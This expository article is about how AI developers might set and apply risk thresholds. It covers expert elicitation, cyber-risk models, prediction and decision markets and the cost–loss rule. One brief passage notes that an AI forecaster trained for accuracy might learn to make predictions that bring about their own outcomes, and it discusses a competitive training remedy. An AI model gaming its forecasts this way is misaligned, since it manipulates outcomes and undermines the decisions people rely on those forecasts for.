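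Neither procedure identifies which experts to trust. Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, tries to do this with test questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. Each expert gives ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine out of ten answers. The organiser scores each expert for calibration and for how narrow the ranges are, then weights the expert by the product of the two scores. Experts with very poor calibration can receive zero weight.

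Researchers have disputed for years whether performance weights beat a plain average. Colson and Cooke's *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017) compared the two in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same test questions both set the weights and judged the result. With so few questions, though, an expert can earn a high weight by luck. Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and found no clear advantage for performance weights on questions held back from the weighting. When Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions, performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combined calibration with narrowness.

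The score combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. On the held-back questions, Cooke's performance weights were worse calibrated than equal weights, but scored higher because their ranges were much narrower. That is a good trade-off for many purposes, but it may be a bad one when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because a narrow range that leaves out the truth is more dangerous than a wide one that includes it.

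Cooke's method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. A security specialist may know last year's ransomware figures and still misjudge how much a new AI model will help attackers. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to participants' views on long-term risk, so it isn't obvious which test would identify the right experts.

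### Turning test scores into risk estimates

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to apply these procedures to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps that the team developed to model cyberattack risk.

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities, 560 in their example, from which they keep a small, representative set.
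2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, mostly from incident records and past cases.
4. Choose an AI test for each value, such as a set of hacking problems, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each value would be if a given task were the hardest one that the attackers' AI could solve.
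6. Have a computer draw values from the experts' ranges many times over and combine them, which produces a spread of possible annual damage.

The third step has the best support because data exist for it. As a check, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is one reviewer in one field, but it shows an expert can catch a bad number when there are records to compare it with.

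Nobody has records for the fifth step, and errors there multiply. If an attack has six stages and one expert gives each a 60% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. If another expert gives each stage 80%, it succeeds about 26% of the time. A modest difference in temperament thus becomes a fivefold disagreement about the overall risk. The method sensibly takes all the values in each draw from a single expert, so that a pessimist's numbers stay together. Drawing each stage from a different expert would mix the two views and hide how far apart they are. Every expert is equally likely to be drawn, so the method doesn't use Cooke's weights.

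### One parameter, five experts

An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried the fifth step on a single number, the chance that a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems succeeds in creating malware to use there. Professional forecasters put that chance at 25% without AI.

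The experts looked at five hacking problems from Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each problem, they estimated the group's chance of success if that problem was the hardest its AI could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per problem, including discussion.

Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left halfway through. The remaining seven answered every question, but the team excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the questions. The published final estimates come from five people for all five problems and from two more for only the first two, probably the pair who left early.

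| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the hardest problem, every answer is either 38% or between 70% and 75%. The mean is 58%, which neither group would have endorsed. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than competition problems, so solving the problems is weak evidence that an AI could help with an attack. More hacking tests wouldn't settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggest trials that directly measure how much AI helps people with a realistic task.

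Discussion had both good and bad effects. One person in Group B lowered their answer to the easiest problem from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. That looks like a corrected misunderstanding, which is what the IDEA protocol is for. But on the fourth problem, a member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues say 55% and 60%, moving further from Group B. The five answers to the hardest problem amount to little more than two opinions, one from each group. The gap between the groups was already visible in people's first answers to the second problem, so the groups' make-up may explain some of it. Still, an organiser who had run only one group would have reported a strong consensus at either 72% or 38%.

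More time and a clearer question would probably reduce the spread in estimates. Participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI solved the problem every time or only once. Some also felt drawn to raise their estimate at each step because the problems came in order of difficulty.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

At the end of 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published the full application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack but asked a panel about only one, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 experts and nine agreed. They asked each expert to estimate ten values at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 questions, and to answer each question twice, with a range and reasons every time. This takes weeks or months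 of part-time work, which helps explain why such panels stay small.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more when the AI was assumed to be able to solve a harder task. The panel was therefore least informative about the most capable systems, for which a developer would most want its help.

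For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones. When estimating quantities, it tended to predict less help from AI and was more certain than the humans, especially at high levels of ability. Five characters played by one model probably share most of their errors, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula they may be worth barely more than one forecaster. In an earlier test, the simulated experts had agreed closely with one of the pilot's two human groups, but the two groups disagreed so widely that this agreement offers little reassurance.

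Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that others can see exactly where they disagree, and numbers do this better than words like "significant". The ranges in the methodology paper describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the total where rare, enormous losses dominate. Murray and colleagues would model those losses separately.

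### An attempt at common thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to turn the differing thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into shared minimum standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They got a different kind of answer for each risk area.

For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten types of attack and guessed how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it. For stolen passwords, for example, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts, and $10,000 of harm per success, which gives $19.2 billion a year in added harm. The total for all ten types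 is $67.9 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues call this figure illustrative. They chose the inputs themselves, without a panel, and adjusted the ten types to add up to $500 billion. The numbers are also imprecise. In one of their own cross-checks, multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack on a large company gives an 8.4% chance of success, while a test on a simulated network suggests 60%.

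They do defend one conclusion, that open public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. It holds if the starting figure is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, or if the estimate of $68 billion in added harm is 60 times too high. (The $1 billion comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which applies it to a single incident, so it is only a rough yardstick for a yearly total.) The defence is fair, but the estimate leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI. The estimate would also be very hard to check, because $68 billion is less than a seventh of the starting figure, which is itself uncertain by a factor of ten.

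The total also depends little on the ability in question. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that can't complete a single attack on the simulated network, because most of the harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware. A dollar threshold would therefore hardly distinguish such a model from Mythos Preview.

Perhaps for this reason, the proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't use the dollar figure. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes a 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models never managed this. GPT-5.5 did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had already met the threshold when it was proposed. Anterola and colleagues also sketch higher thresholds for future models.

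They would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the matter. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this condition. The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and it takes 59 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. A developer can run 59 attempts in days, but a panel would need many years to collect 59 outcomes.

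For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no base rates for attempts, success or harm. They also found no test that covers the whole path from planning to release, that several organisations have validated, and that models haven't already mastered. They say a threshold would instead need expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at the hardest practical stages, such as obtaining materials and producing a usable weapon. No panel has yet supplied these estimates. Even a good panel's estimates couldn't be checked against outcomes, so they would remain structured opinion.

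They would ignore AI's help with planning and ideas because it barely changes the absolute risk of a successful attack while the practical stages remain so hard. But the total chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Ignoring planning and ideas could therefore hide a large relative increase in risk.

The threshold for automated research doesn't require a risk estimate. OpenAI describes it as progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, and Anthropic describes it as a doubled rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both definitions imply an extra year of progress at the baseline rate. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months, measured on an index of many benchmarks. Mythos Preview came out at about 2.7 times the trend for Anthropic's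 models, so it didn't cross the threshold.

Anyone with the scores can repeat that calculation, but the factor of five comes from the companies' own wording, not from any analysis of when faster progress becomes dangerous. Agreeing on a common minimum makes the companies easier to compare but keeps whatever guesswork went into the originals.

### What 166 experts agreed on

A larger panel doesn't necessarily produce a number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to give their views on 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. The 166 who took part came from government, business, universities and civil society.

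The participants largely agreed on procedure. They thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one, and that authorities should be able to enforce it. They also thought that companies should disclose when they exceed a threshold, and that different decisions need different thresholds, so the threshold for a closer look can differ from the one for stopping development. Most accepted that conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and that reliable methods for estimating those risks are lacking.

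Participants disagreed about the details, such as how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and how much weight to give the computing power used in training. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. The survey may have understated this doubt because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, it never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and its 98 statements about how to design them could suggest that they were.

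These are opinions from 2024, and many participants came from one network of policy experts convened by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Still, their agreement that reliable risk estimates don't exist is a problem for any rule that would act on one. It also supports adding outsiders to a developer's panel. A separate reason to add them is that averaging cancels less error when panelists share the same mistakes.

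### Setting a threshold, judging a crossing and stating a risk

Small panels are best suited to setting thresholds. Experts can name the abilities that matter and explain how each leads to harm, and their disagreements show where to leave a margin. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before the criminals in SaferAI's pilot have a 50% chance of creating their malware. Group A's answers reach 50% somewhere between the two-hour and the four-hour problem, while Group B's never do. A cautious developer would add the safeguards at the two-hour problem. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for margins of this kind because estimates for rare events may give only a very broad range. However, experts' training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

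A test with enough attempts is better than any panel at judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Where no good test exists, a small group is more useful for warning that a model may have crossed it than for confirming that it hasn't. If one employee can show that a model did a researcher's job unaided, it matters little that 15 others never saw it happen, but no comparable demonstration could prove that the model lacks the ability. Someone still has to check the employee's demonstration, since early reports of such feats at Anthropic turned out to be exaggerated.

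A dozen experts are weakest at estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because nothing can correct them. A developer that asks for such a number should publish every expert's estimate and reasons, not just the average. It will probably learn more by asking the same people to compare two situations, such as the risk with and without a particular safeguard. An expert who overstates both risks threefold still gets the ratio right, so some of the shared errors that distort a panel's estimate of a single risk cancel out when it compares two.

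## What happens to a forecast when it triggers an action?

A forecast that triggers an action can make itself wrong. If a high estimate of harm would lead a company to pause, and the pause would prevent the harm, traders who expect this won't pay a high price. A conditional forecast, which estimates the harm if nobody pauses, removes this circularity but creates other problems. The people who supply the forecast may also care more about influencing the decision than about being right.

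### A price that can't settle

Suppose a serious accident has a 30% chance of happening if a developer continues training a model and a 5% chance if it pauses, and everyone knows this. The developer has promised to pause if a contract on the accident costs 20 cents or more at noon on Friday.

The contract is worth 5 cents if its price reaches 20 cents, because that starts the pause, and 30 cents if training continues. No price can therefore match the contract's value. At a price of 30 cents, for example, the pause would start and the contract would be worth 5 cents, while at a price of 5 cents, training would continue and it would be worth 30.

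The market will still show a price at noon. Before then, a trader who thinks the pause has probability *q* should pay 30 − 25*q* cents, which is exactly 20 cents when *q* is 40%. The price may therefore stay near the trigger, where a small trade just before noon would determine whether the pause happens.

The same problem arises with other figures. If a pause always removes 25 percentage points of risk, no correct price exists for any underlying risk from 20% up to 45%. At 50%, the rule works because a price of 25 cents triggers the pause and matches the 25% risk that remains. If a pause instead cuts every risk to a sixth of its original level, the rule fails for everything above 20%, because even a certain disaster would become a 17% risk.

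Other actions make a forecast come true. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model. A developer will rush out its own model if the market puts that chance at 20% or more, and rushing would provoke the rival and raise the chance to 30%. Both 10 and 30 cents are then correct prices for a contract that pays $1 if the dangerous release happens. Someone who pushes the price from 10 to 20 cents can profit when it rises to 30. Normally, other traders counter manipulation because they can make money by correcting a wrong price, but that doesn't help once the developer's rush has made the higher price correct.

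### Central banks and boards of directors

Economists found this problem in monetary policy. A central bank might raise interest rates whenever private forecasts of inflation exceed its target. If it responded perfectly, forecasters would always expect inflation to hit the target, and the bank would learn nothing from their honest forecasts. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that strict targeting of forecasts typically leaves no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that fits both the policy and its results. Their argument applies to professional forecasters' stated views as well as market prices, so replacing a market with a panel wouldn't avoid the problem. They concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

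*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies decision-makers who use their judgment after reading a price. A company's middling share price may mean that its chief executive is mediocre, or that the chief executive is terrible and investors expect the board to find a better one. In the pause example, a price of 5 cents could likewise mean that training is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous and traders expect a pause.

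The board can tell the two cases apart if its own information about the risk is good enough. In the model, the decision-maker has a private estimate with a known margin of error, and can act correctly if that margin is less than half the effect of the action. For a pause that removes 25 points of risk, the developer's own estimate would have to be within 12.5 points of the truth. If the estimate is much more accurate than that, acting correctly is the only equilibrium. Closer to the limit, the decision-maker may act correctly, but it may also settle into acting too often or too rarely. Beyond the limit, there is no equilibrium in which the decision-maker always acts correctly, and if its information is poor enough, there is no equilibrium.

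A market price is therefore a weak substitute for a developer's own tests, since the developer needs those tests to understand the price. This holds even if traders collectively know the exact state of the company, as Bond and colleagues assume. A price set by five traders guessing about an unreleased model would be much less informative.

Committing to a rule in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Bond and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who commits to a rule based on one price must make the wrong decision over a range of cases at least as wide as the effect of the action. If a pause always lowers the risk by 25 points, the decision will be wrong over a range of risks at least 25 points wide.

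The rule can also discourage the best-informed traders from trading. Suppose a trader knows that continued training carries a 30% risk and sees the contract at 15 cents. Buying seems to offer an expected gain of 15 cents per contract. But if the purchase pushes the price over the trigger, the pause leaves the contract worth 5 cents, and the trader loses at least 10 cents despite having given a useful warning. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models a related effect, in which a government's reliance on prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know.

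### Bonds that convert at a trigger price

After the 2008 financial crisis, some economists proposed that banks issue bonds that automatically turn into shares when the bank's share price falls below a set level. This would reduce a bank's debts when it was in trouble. Conversion changes what the existing shares are worth, so the share price depends on whether traders expect conversion.

Suppose a bank's bonds convert into shares when its share price falls below $5. If the shares are worth $5.50 without conversion, and conversion would take $2 from that value, then $5.50 and $3.50 are both consistent prices, because only the lower one triggers conversion. If the shares are worth $3.50 without conversion, and conversion would add $2, neither price is consistent. A price of $3.50 would trigger conversion and make the shares worth $5.50, but a price of $5.50 wouldn't trigger it, so they would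 be worth only $3.50. Sundaresan and Wang (2010) concluded in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* that such bonds generally lead to several possible prices or to none.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) overturned part of that conclusion. They found an error in a later version of the theory and showed that a single price can exist when conversion penalises shareholders. Their correction applies to triggers whose action pushes the price further in the direction it was already moving. A pause triggered by a high price for harm does the opposite, because it lowers that price. The closest match among bonds is a conversion that adds value to the shares, which their correction doesn't cover.

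The Cleveland Fed's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018) reports that all the contingent convertible bonds issued by then had triggers based on accounting figures, so banks offered no evidence on price triggers. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested price triggers in a laboratory with 424 students in 34 sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with a true value between $2 and $8. Six were given the true value and four were given a figure 60 cents lower, but none knew which group they were in. Conversion was the right decision when the true value was below $5.

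With no conversion, prices were typically within about 20 cents of the true value. With an automatic trigger and a conversion that added $2, the outcome was wrong 58% of the time for true values up to 60 cents below the trigger. When conversion took away $2, the outcome was wrong 67% of the time for true values up to 60 cents above the trigger. The mechanism worked well when the true value was far from the trigger.

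In other sessions, students acting as regulators saw the price, decided whether to convert, and earned a bonus for being right. When conversion added value, they were wrong 34% of the time just below $5 and 50% of the time just above it, and they made mistakes over a wider range of values than the automatic trigger did. In a second experiment, regulators had a 50% chance of learning the true value. Traders tended to assume that the regulators always knew it, which made prices misleading when they didn't. When conversion added value, the automatic trigger did better than the regulators in every version of both experiments.

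That result counts against the view that human judgment always improves on a mechanical rule. But these regulators had little information besides a price, whereas a developer also has test results and can investigate for weeks. The high error rate near the trigger is the finding that applies best to developers, since ten traders who almost knew the answer still got it wrong more than half the time.

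### Gradual responses and side markets

Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, discussed several fixes. One is to choose a conversion that leaves the share price unchanged, but the AI safety equivalent would be a pause that leaves the risk unchanged, which would be pointless. A more promising fix is to make the response gradual.

Suppose the developer slows training in proportion to the price, from no slowdown at 10 cents to a full pause at 30 cents, and each part of the slowdown removes a matching part of the 25 points. The price then has to satisfy

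*p* = 30 − 25 × (*p* − 10)/20,

which gives about 18.9 cents and a 44% slowdown. This price is stable, and it rises steadily with the underlying danger, so people can work out one from the other. However, the risk is still 19%, not the 5% that a full pause would achieve. Some decisions can't be gradual either, because a company can't publish 44% of a model's weights.

Another repair adds a second contract that pays if the company pauses. Suppose the accident contract costs 5 cents. If the pause contract costs 98 cents, traders must think that continuing would be dangerous, but if it costs 2 cents, they think continuing would be fairly safe. In theory, the two prices give a decision-maker enough information to act correctly, however poor their own tests are. In Davis and colleagues' laboratory experiments, such a market brought prices somewhat closer to true values but did little to reduce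 the number of wrong decisions. It would also need two reliable prices, and there may not be enough traders to produce even one.

### Forecasting harm on the assumption of no pause

A conditional contract avoids the circularity by changing the question. It pays a dollar if an accident happens and training continued, pays nothing if training continued safely, and refunds everyone if the company paused. At a price *c*, a buyer's expected gain is

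(chance of no pause) × (chance of an accident without a pause − *c*).

The break-even price depends only on the second factor, so 30 cents is correct however likely the pause is. The price of a matching contract gives the risk if there is a pause. The economist Robin Hanson calls markets that compare options this way "decision markets".

Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) illustrates the advantage of conditional contracts with an election in which the Democratic candidate, Graham Platner, might have withdrawn. Observers could estimate the effect of a withdrawal from ordinary markets only because one price moved 87 points in a day. Conditional contracts would have shown an estimate all along.

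The refund creates a serious problem when the price is also the trigger. Every bet is void if the price is high enough to start a pause, so an informed trader can profit only by keeping the price below that level. Take the automated market from earlier, with *b* set to 100 and a price of 10%. A trader who knows that the true risk is 30% can raise the price to 30%, but this starts the pause and the trader only gets a refund. By stopping at 19.9%, just below the trigger, the trader lets the dangerous training continue and can expect to gain about 12.5 units.

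The refund also lets traders force a pause for free. Anyone who pushes the price above 20% and keeps it there gets their money back, whatever the true risk. Other traders can profit from a false alarm only if they have enough money to push the price back below the trigger.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, trace the difficulty to the fact that a forecast about an action can't be scored if the action isn't taken. Their solution is to choose the action by lottery. According to their theorem, as stated in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a decision market strictly rewards honesty if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser compensates for unlikely options by making larger payments when they are chosen.

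In the example, the developer could let training continue one time in 100 when the price would trigger a pause, and multiply the trader's winnings or losses by 100 whenever training continues this way. The trader would then expect to gain about 15.4 units by honestly reporting 30%, more than by stopping at 19.9%. But the trader could lose about 2,500 units after a safe run, instead of 25. The developer would also sometimes have to continue training that it believed had a 30% chance of causing an accident. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) presents this need to take apparently inferior actions as the method's main drawback and proposes proxy forecasts to avoid it.

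Deciding by lottery may be acceptable for small, reversible choices, such as which of two monitoring systems to try first, but it is very hard to defend when the wrong choice could be catastrophic.

### When the decision reveals a secret

Conditional prices can mislead even when every trader is honest. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets (futarchy), Dynomight argues that these prices reflect what tends to happen when a decision is made, which can differ from what the decision causes. For example, people with high vitamin D levels die at a lower rate, partly because they are thinner and richer, so a bet on someone's survival is worth more if their vitamin D is high, but that doesn't mean taking the vitamin would save them.

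A developer's secret test results could have the same effect. Suppose the results are equally likely to be good or bad, traders can't see them, and the developer pauses only if they are bad.

| Secret test results | Risk if training continues | Risk if the company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 52% | 9% |
| Good | 8% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 30% | 5% |
| Conditional market price | 8 cents | 9 cents |

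A pause greatly reduces the risk whatever the test results. But training pauses only after bad results and continues only after good ones, so the "pause" contract trades at 9 cents and the "no pause" contract at 8. Someone comparing the two prices would conclude that pausing slightly increases the risk.

Hanson has known about this since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, argues that the bias occurs only if new information appears after people trade and somebody then uses it to decide. A Manifold user tested this with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A day before the market closed, everyone would learn which way coin B always landed. The coin with the higher price at the close would be flipped, and bets on the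 other would be refunded.

Traders priced coin B well above coin A, even though B was slightly less likely to land heads, because they expected a refund if B turned out to be the tails coin and a win if it didn't. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were correct by the time the market closed, but described a variant in which the bias would last until the close. Hanson agreed that prices are biased in both cases but argued that practical decision markets can avoid this sequence.

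*Decision Selection Bias*, an article on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes remedies that follow from that order of events. It recommends that decision-makers reveal what they know or let informed insiders trade, announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, and read prices over a short period. If the right moment is unclear, they can run a new market at each step with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. For an AI developer, this could mean holding back one approved release in 20, which is much safer than randomly overriding a pause. But it mainly improves the estimate of what happens without a release, and the developer most needs the estimate for releasing.

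Dynomight thinks the bias remains even if the market makes the decision and no outside information arrives. Suppose a bet on a bent coin stands only if the price ends above 50 cents. A trader who puts the chance of heads at 40% should bid a little more than 40 cents, because the bet will stand only if other traders have reasons for optimism. One reader replied that this reasoning fails for any bid that would itself push the price over the threshold, so the market may still choose the best option even if its prices are slightly off. That would be enough for choosing between two options, but a safety rule that acts at 20% depends on an accurate probability.

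Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a decision with a fixed date and little secret information. They are difficult for an AI developer to meet, because its test results keep arriving and may be too sensitive to publish. The remaining option is to let employees trade, but companies and prosecutors are trying to stop that.

### Betting on AI releases

Wagers on the latest OpenAI model once reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. At about the same time, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11 to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce within a year that it had developed AGI. Hundreds of employees may know when a model is due, and a few executives decide what the company announces.

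The best-documented insider cases involve other kinds of secrets. The Google engineer charged in May 2026 allegedly made about $1.2 million from more than 20 contracts on the company's search rankings. A month earlier, prosecutors charged a soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 by betting on a US operation to capture Venezuela's president. According to Intelligize, prosecutors said the soldier had helped plan the operation. An employee who bets on a model's release date while working on the release would be in a similar position.

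Some companies restrict employees' prediction-market bets more strictly than others. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars employees from taking any position connected to the company, while OpenAI bans betting with confidential information. Anthropic has considered making employees schedule share sales in advance once it goes public, but Intelligize notes that such a plan wouldn't cover bets on when a model will be released.

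These rules exclude the people whose information would make a price worth following. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets could help the public and policymakers by revealing what insiders at AI companies know. It also warns that dangerous information could leak, and that staff might change their behaviour if they expected leaks. A developer could try to get the benefit through an internal market with small stakes, but outsiders would then have to trust the developer to report the price.

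Traders who can change the outcome pose a different problem from traders who only know it. Someone who holds contracts that pay out on a security breach can profit by allowing one to happen. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) model two traders who can each take costly actions to influence the event they are betting on. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that about $1.28 million shifted from ordinary to more sophisticated traders over two months in the Polymarket Bitcoin contracts described earlier. Sabotaging a safety measure is a crime and much riskier than buying Bitcoin, so it is probably a smaller worry than employees delaying a report or interpreting a vague result in their own favour.

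People can also have a stake in the decision itself. If a pause would cut the value of a company's shares by 2%, an employee with $1 million of them would lose $20,000. Moving the price by a few points in a thinly traded market costs far less, so the employee could rationally accept a loss on the market to prevent the pause. A competitor might accept a similar loss to cause one.

### Strategic answers in surveys and panels

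Surveys and panels share some of these problems and avoid others.

| Problem | Markets | Surveys and panels |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes the outcome | Yes | Yes, unless the question says which action to assume |
| The decision reveals secret information | Yes, and traders profit by allowing for it | The organiser can ask people to set it aside |
| Nobody can score forecasts about the action not taken | Yes | Yes, if the organiser pays for accuracy |
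| Wealthier people have more influence | Yes | No, but the organiser chooses who takes part |
| People want a particular decision | Yes, though a false price usually costs money | Yes, and a false answer costs nothing |

A panel's main advantage is that it can answer the causal question directly. An organiser can ask, "If the company were forced to continue, how likely would an accident be?" An expert can answer without guessing what a decision to continue would reveal, whereas a trader would lose money by ignoring that information.

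But it is easy to answer a survey strategically. Anthropic's staff knew from the title and introduction of the February survey what their answers were for. Suppose a developer will pause if the average estimate of 12 employees reaches 20%, and 11 of them average 15%. The twelfth can force a pause by answering 75%, even if they believe the risk is 25%. Someone who opposes a pause can answer zero to lower the average.

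Using the median makes exaggeration useless, because an answer of 75% then has no more effect than one of 25%. If each person wants a pause exactly when they think the risk is above 20%, they do best by answering honestly. But people who want or oppose a pause for other reasons, such as the value of their shares, can still answer on the wrong side of 20%. A lone employee who has seen something the others haven't also has little effect on the median.

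Paying for accuracy could offset some of these motives. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. The organiser would need to know roughly how large that stake is, and a bonus big enough to outweigh $20,000 of share losses for each of 16 employees would be expensive. Sealing the answers may be cheaper. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* shows that, under certain technical conditions, people who report at the same time can have a strict incentive to be honest without any lottery, because none of them knows what the combined answer will be. That uncertainty would be small in a company where everyone already knows their colleagues' views.

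AI forecasters raise the same concern, since a system trained only for accuracy might learn to make predictions that bring about easily predicted outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes training systems to compete at forecasting, so that one system's gain is another's loss. In a simple simulated environment, this training prevented the behaviour, and it reduced the behaviour in a model that had already learned it. Nobody has shown that it works for a real safety decision.

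Successful warnings also look like mistakes afterwards. If a forecaster says 30%, the developer pauses, and the risk falls to 5%, the forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.11, which is worse than the 0.05 or so expected for someone who had said 5%. A company that chose its next panel by these scores would drop the person whose warning it had heeded. To avoid this, the company should record the action each forecast assumed, and leave the forecast unscored if it took a different action.

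## When is an uncertain probability enough to act on?

An uncertain probability is enough to act on when the harm an action is expected to prevent outweighs the burden it imposes. If the harm is severe and the burden is small, a probability of 1% or less can justify acting, even if it comes from a small panel. More burdensome actions need better evidence, partly because changing how a few experts' answers are combined can reverse the decision. Some critics think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too weak for governments to use at all.

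### The cost–loss rule

Suppose an action costs C, whether or not the harm would have happened. If nobody acts, a loss of L occurs with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p*L. If the action prevents a fraction *e* of the loss, the expected total with the action is C + *p*(1 − *e*)L. Acting is cheaper when

C + *p*(1 − *e*)L < *p*L,

which simplifies to

*p* > C/(*e*L).

The right-hand side is the action probability. It is 2% if C is 1, L is 50 and the action prevents the whole loss, and 4% if the action prevents only half the loss.

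Karnofsky used the same principle when proposing thresholds for AI in 2024. A safeguard should reduce expected damage by more than it costs, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. A $1 billion safeguard that prevents half the harm meets this test when the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe is above 2%, or when the probability of a $10 billion one is above 20%. Karnofsky accordingly looked for abilities with a "nontrivial" chance of causing the larger catastrophe or a "substantial" chance of causing the smaller one.

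Both C and *e* are uncertain too. If experts think a safeguard would prevent somewhere between a quarter and all of the harm, the action probability in the first example could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. An action can also create risk, for instance if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead. If acting adds a probability *d* of the same loss, the condition becomes

*p* > (C/L + *d*)/*e*.

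With an added risk of 1%, the action probability in the first example rises from 2% to 3%.

### Mean or median?

Suppose three equally credible experts put the risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%, and the action probability is 2%. A developer that uses their median, 1%, will wait, but one that uses their mean, 2.07%, will act.

The mean is the right choice if one of the experts is correct and the developer has no idea which. The overall chance of harm is then the average of their three estimates, and the cost–loss rule depends on that chance. The median would still be 1% even if the most worried expert had said 50%, so it ignores how much there is to lose if that expert is right.

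But the mean can depend heavily on one person. If the most worried expert had said 4.7% instead of 5%, the mean would have been 1.97% and the developer would have waited, even though nobody can tell a 4.7% risk of catastrophe from a 5% one.

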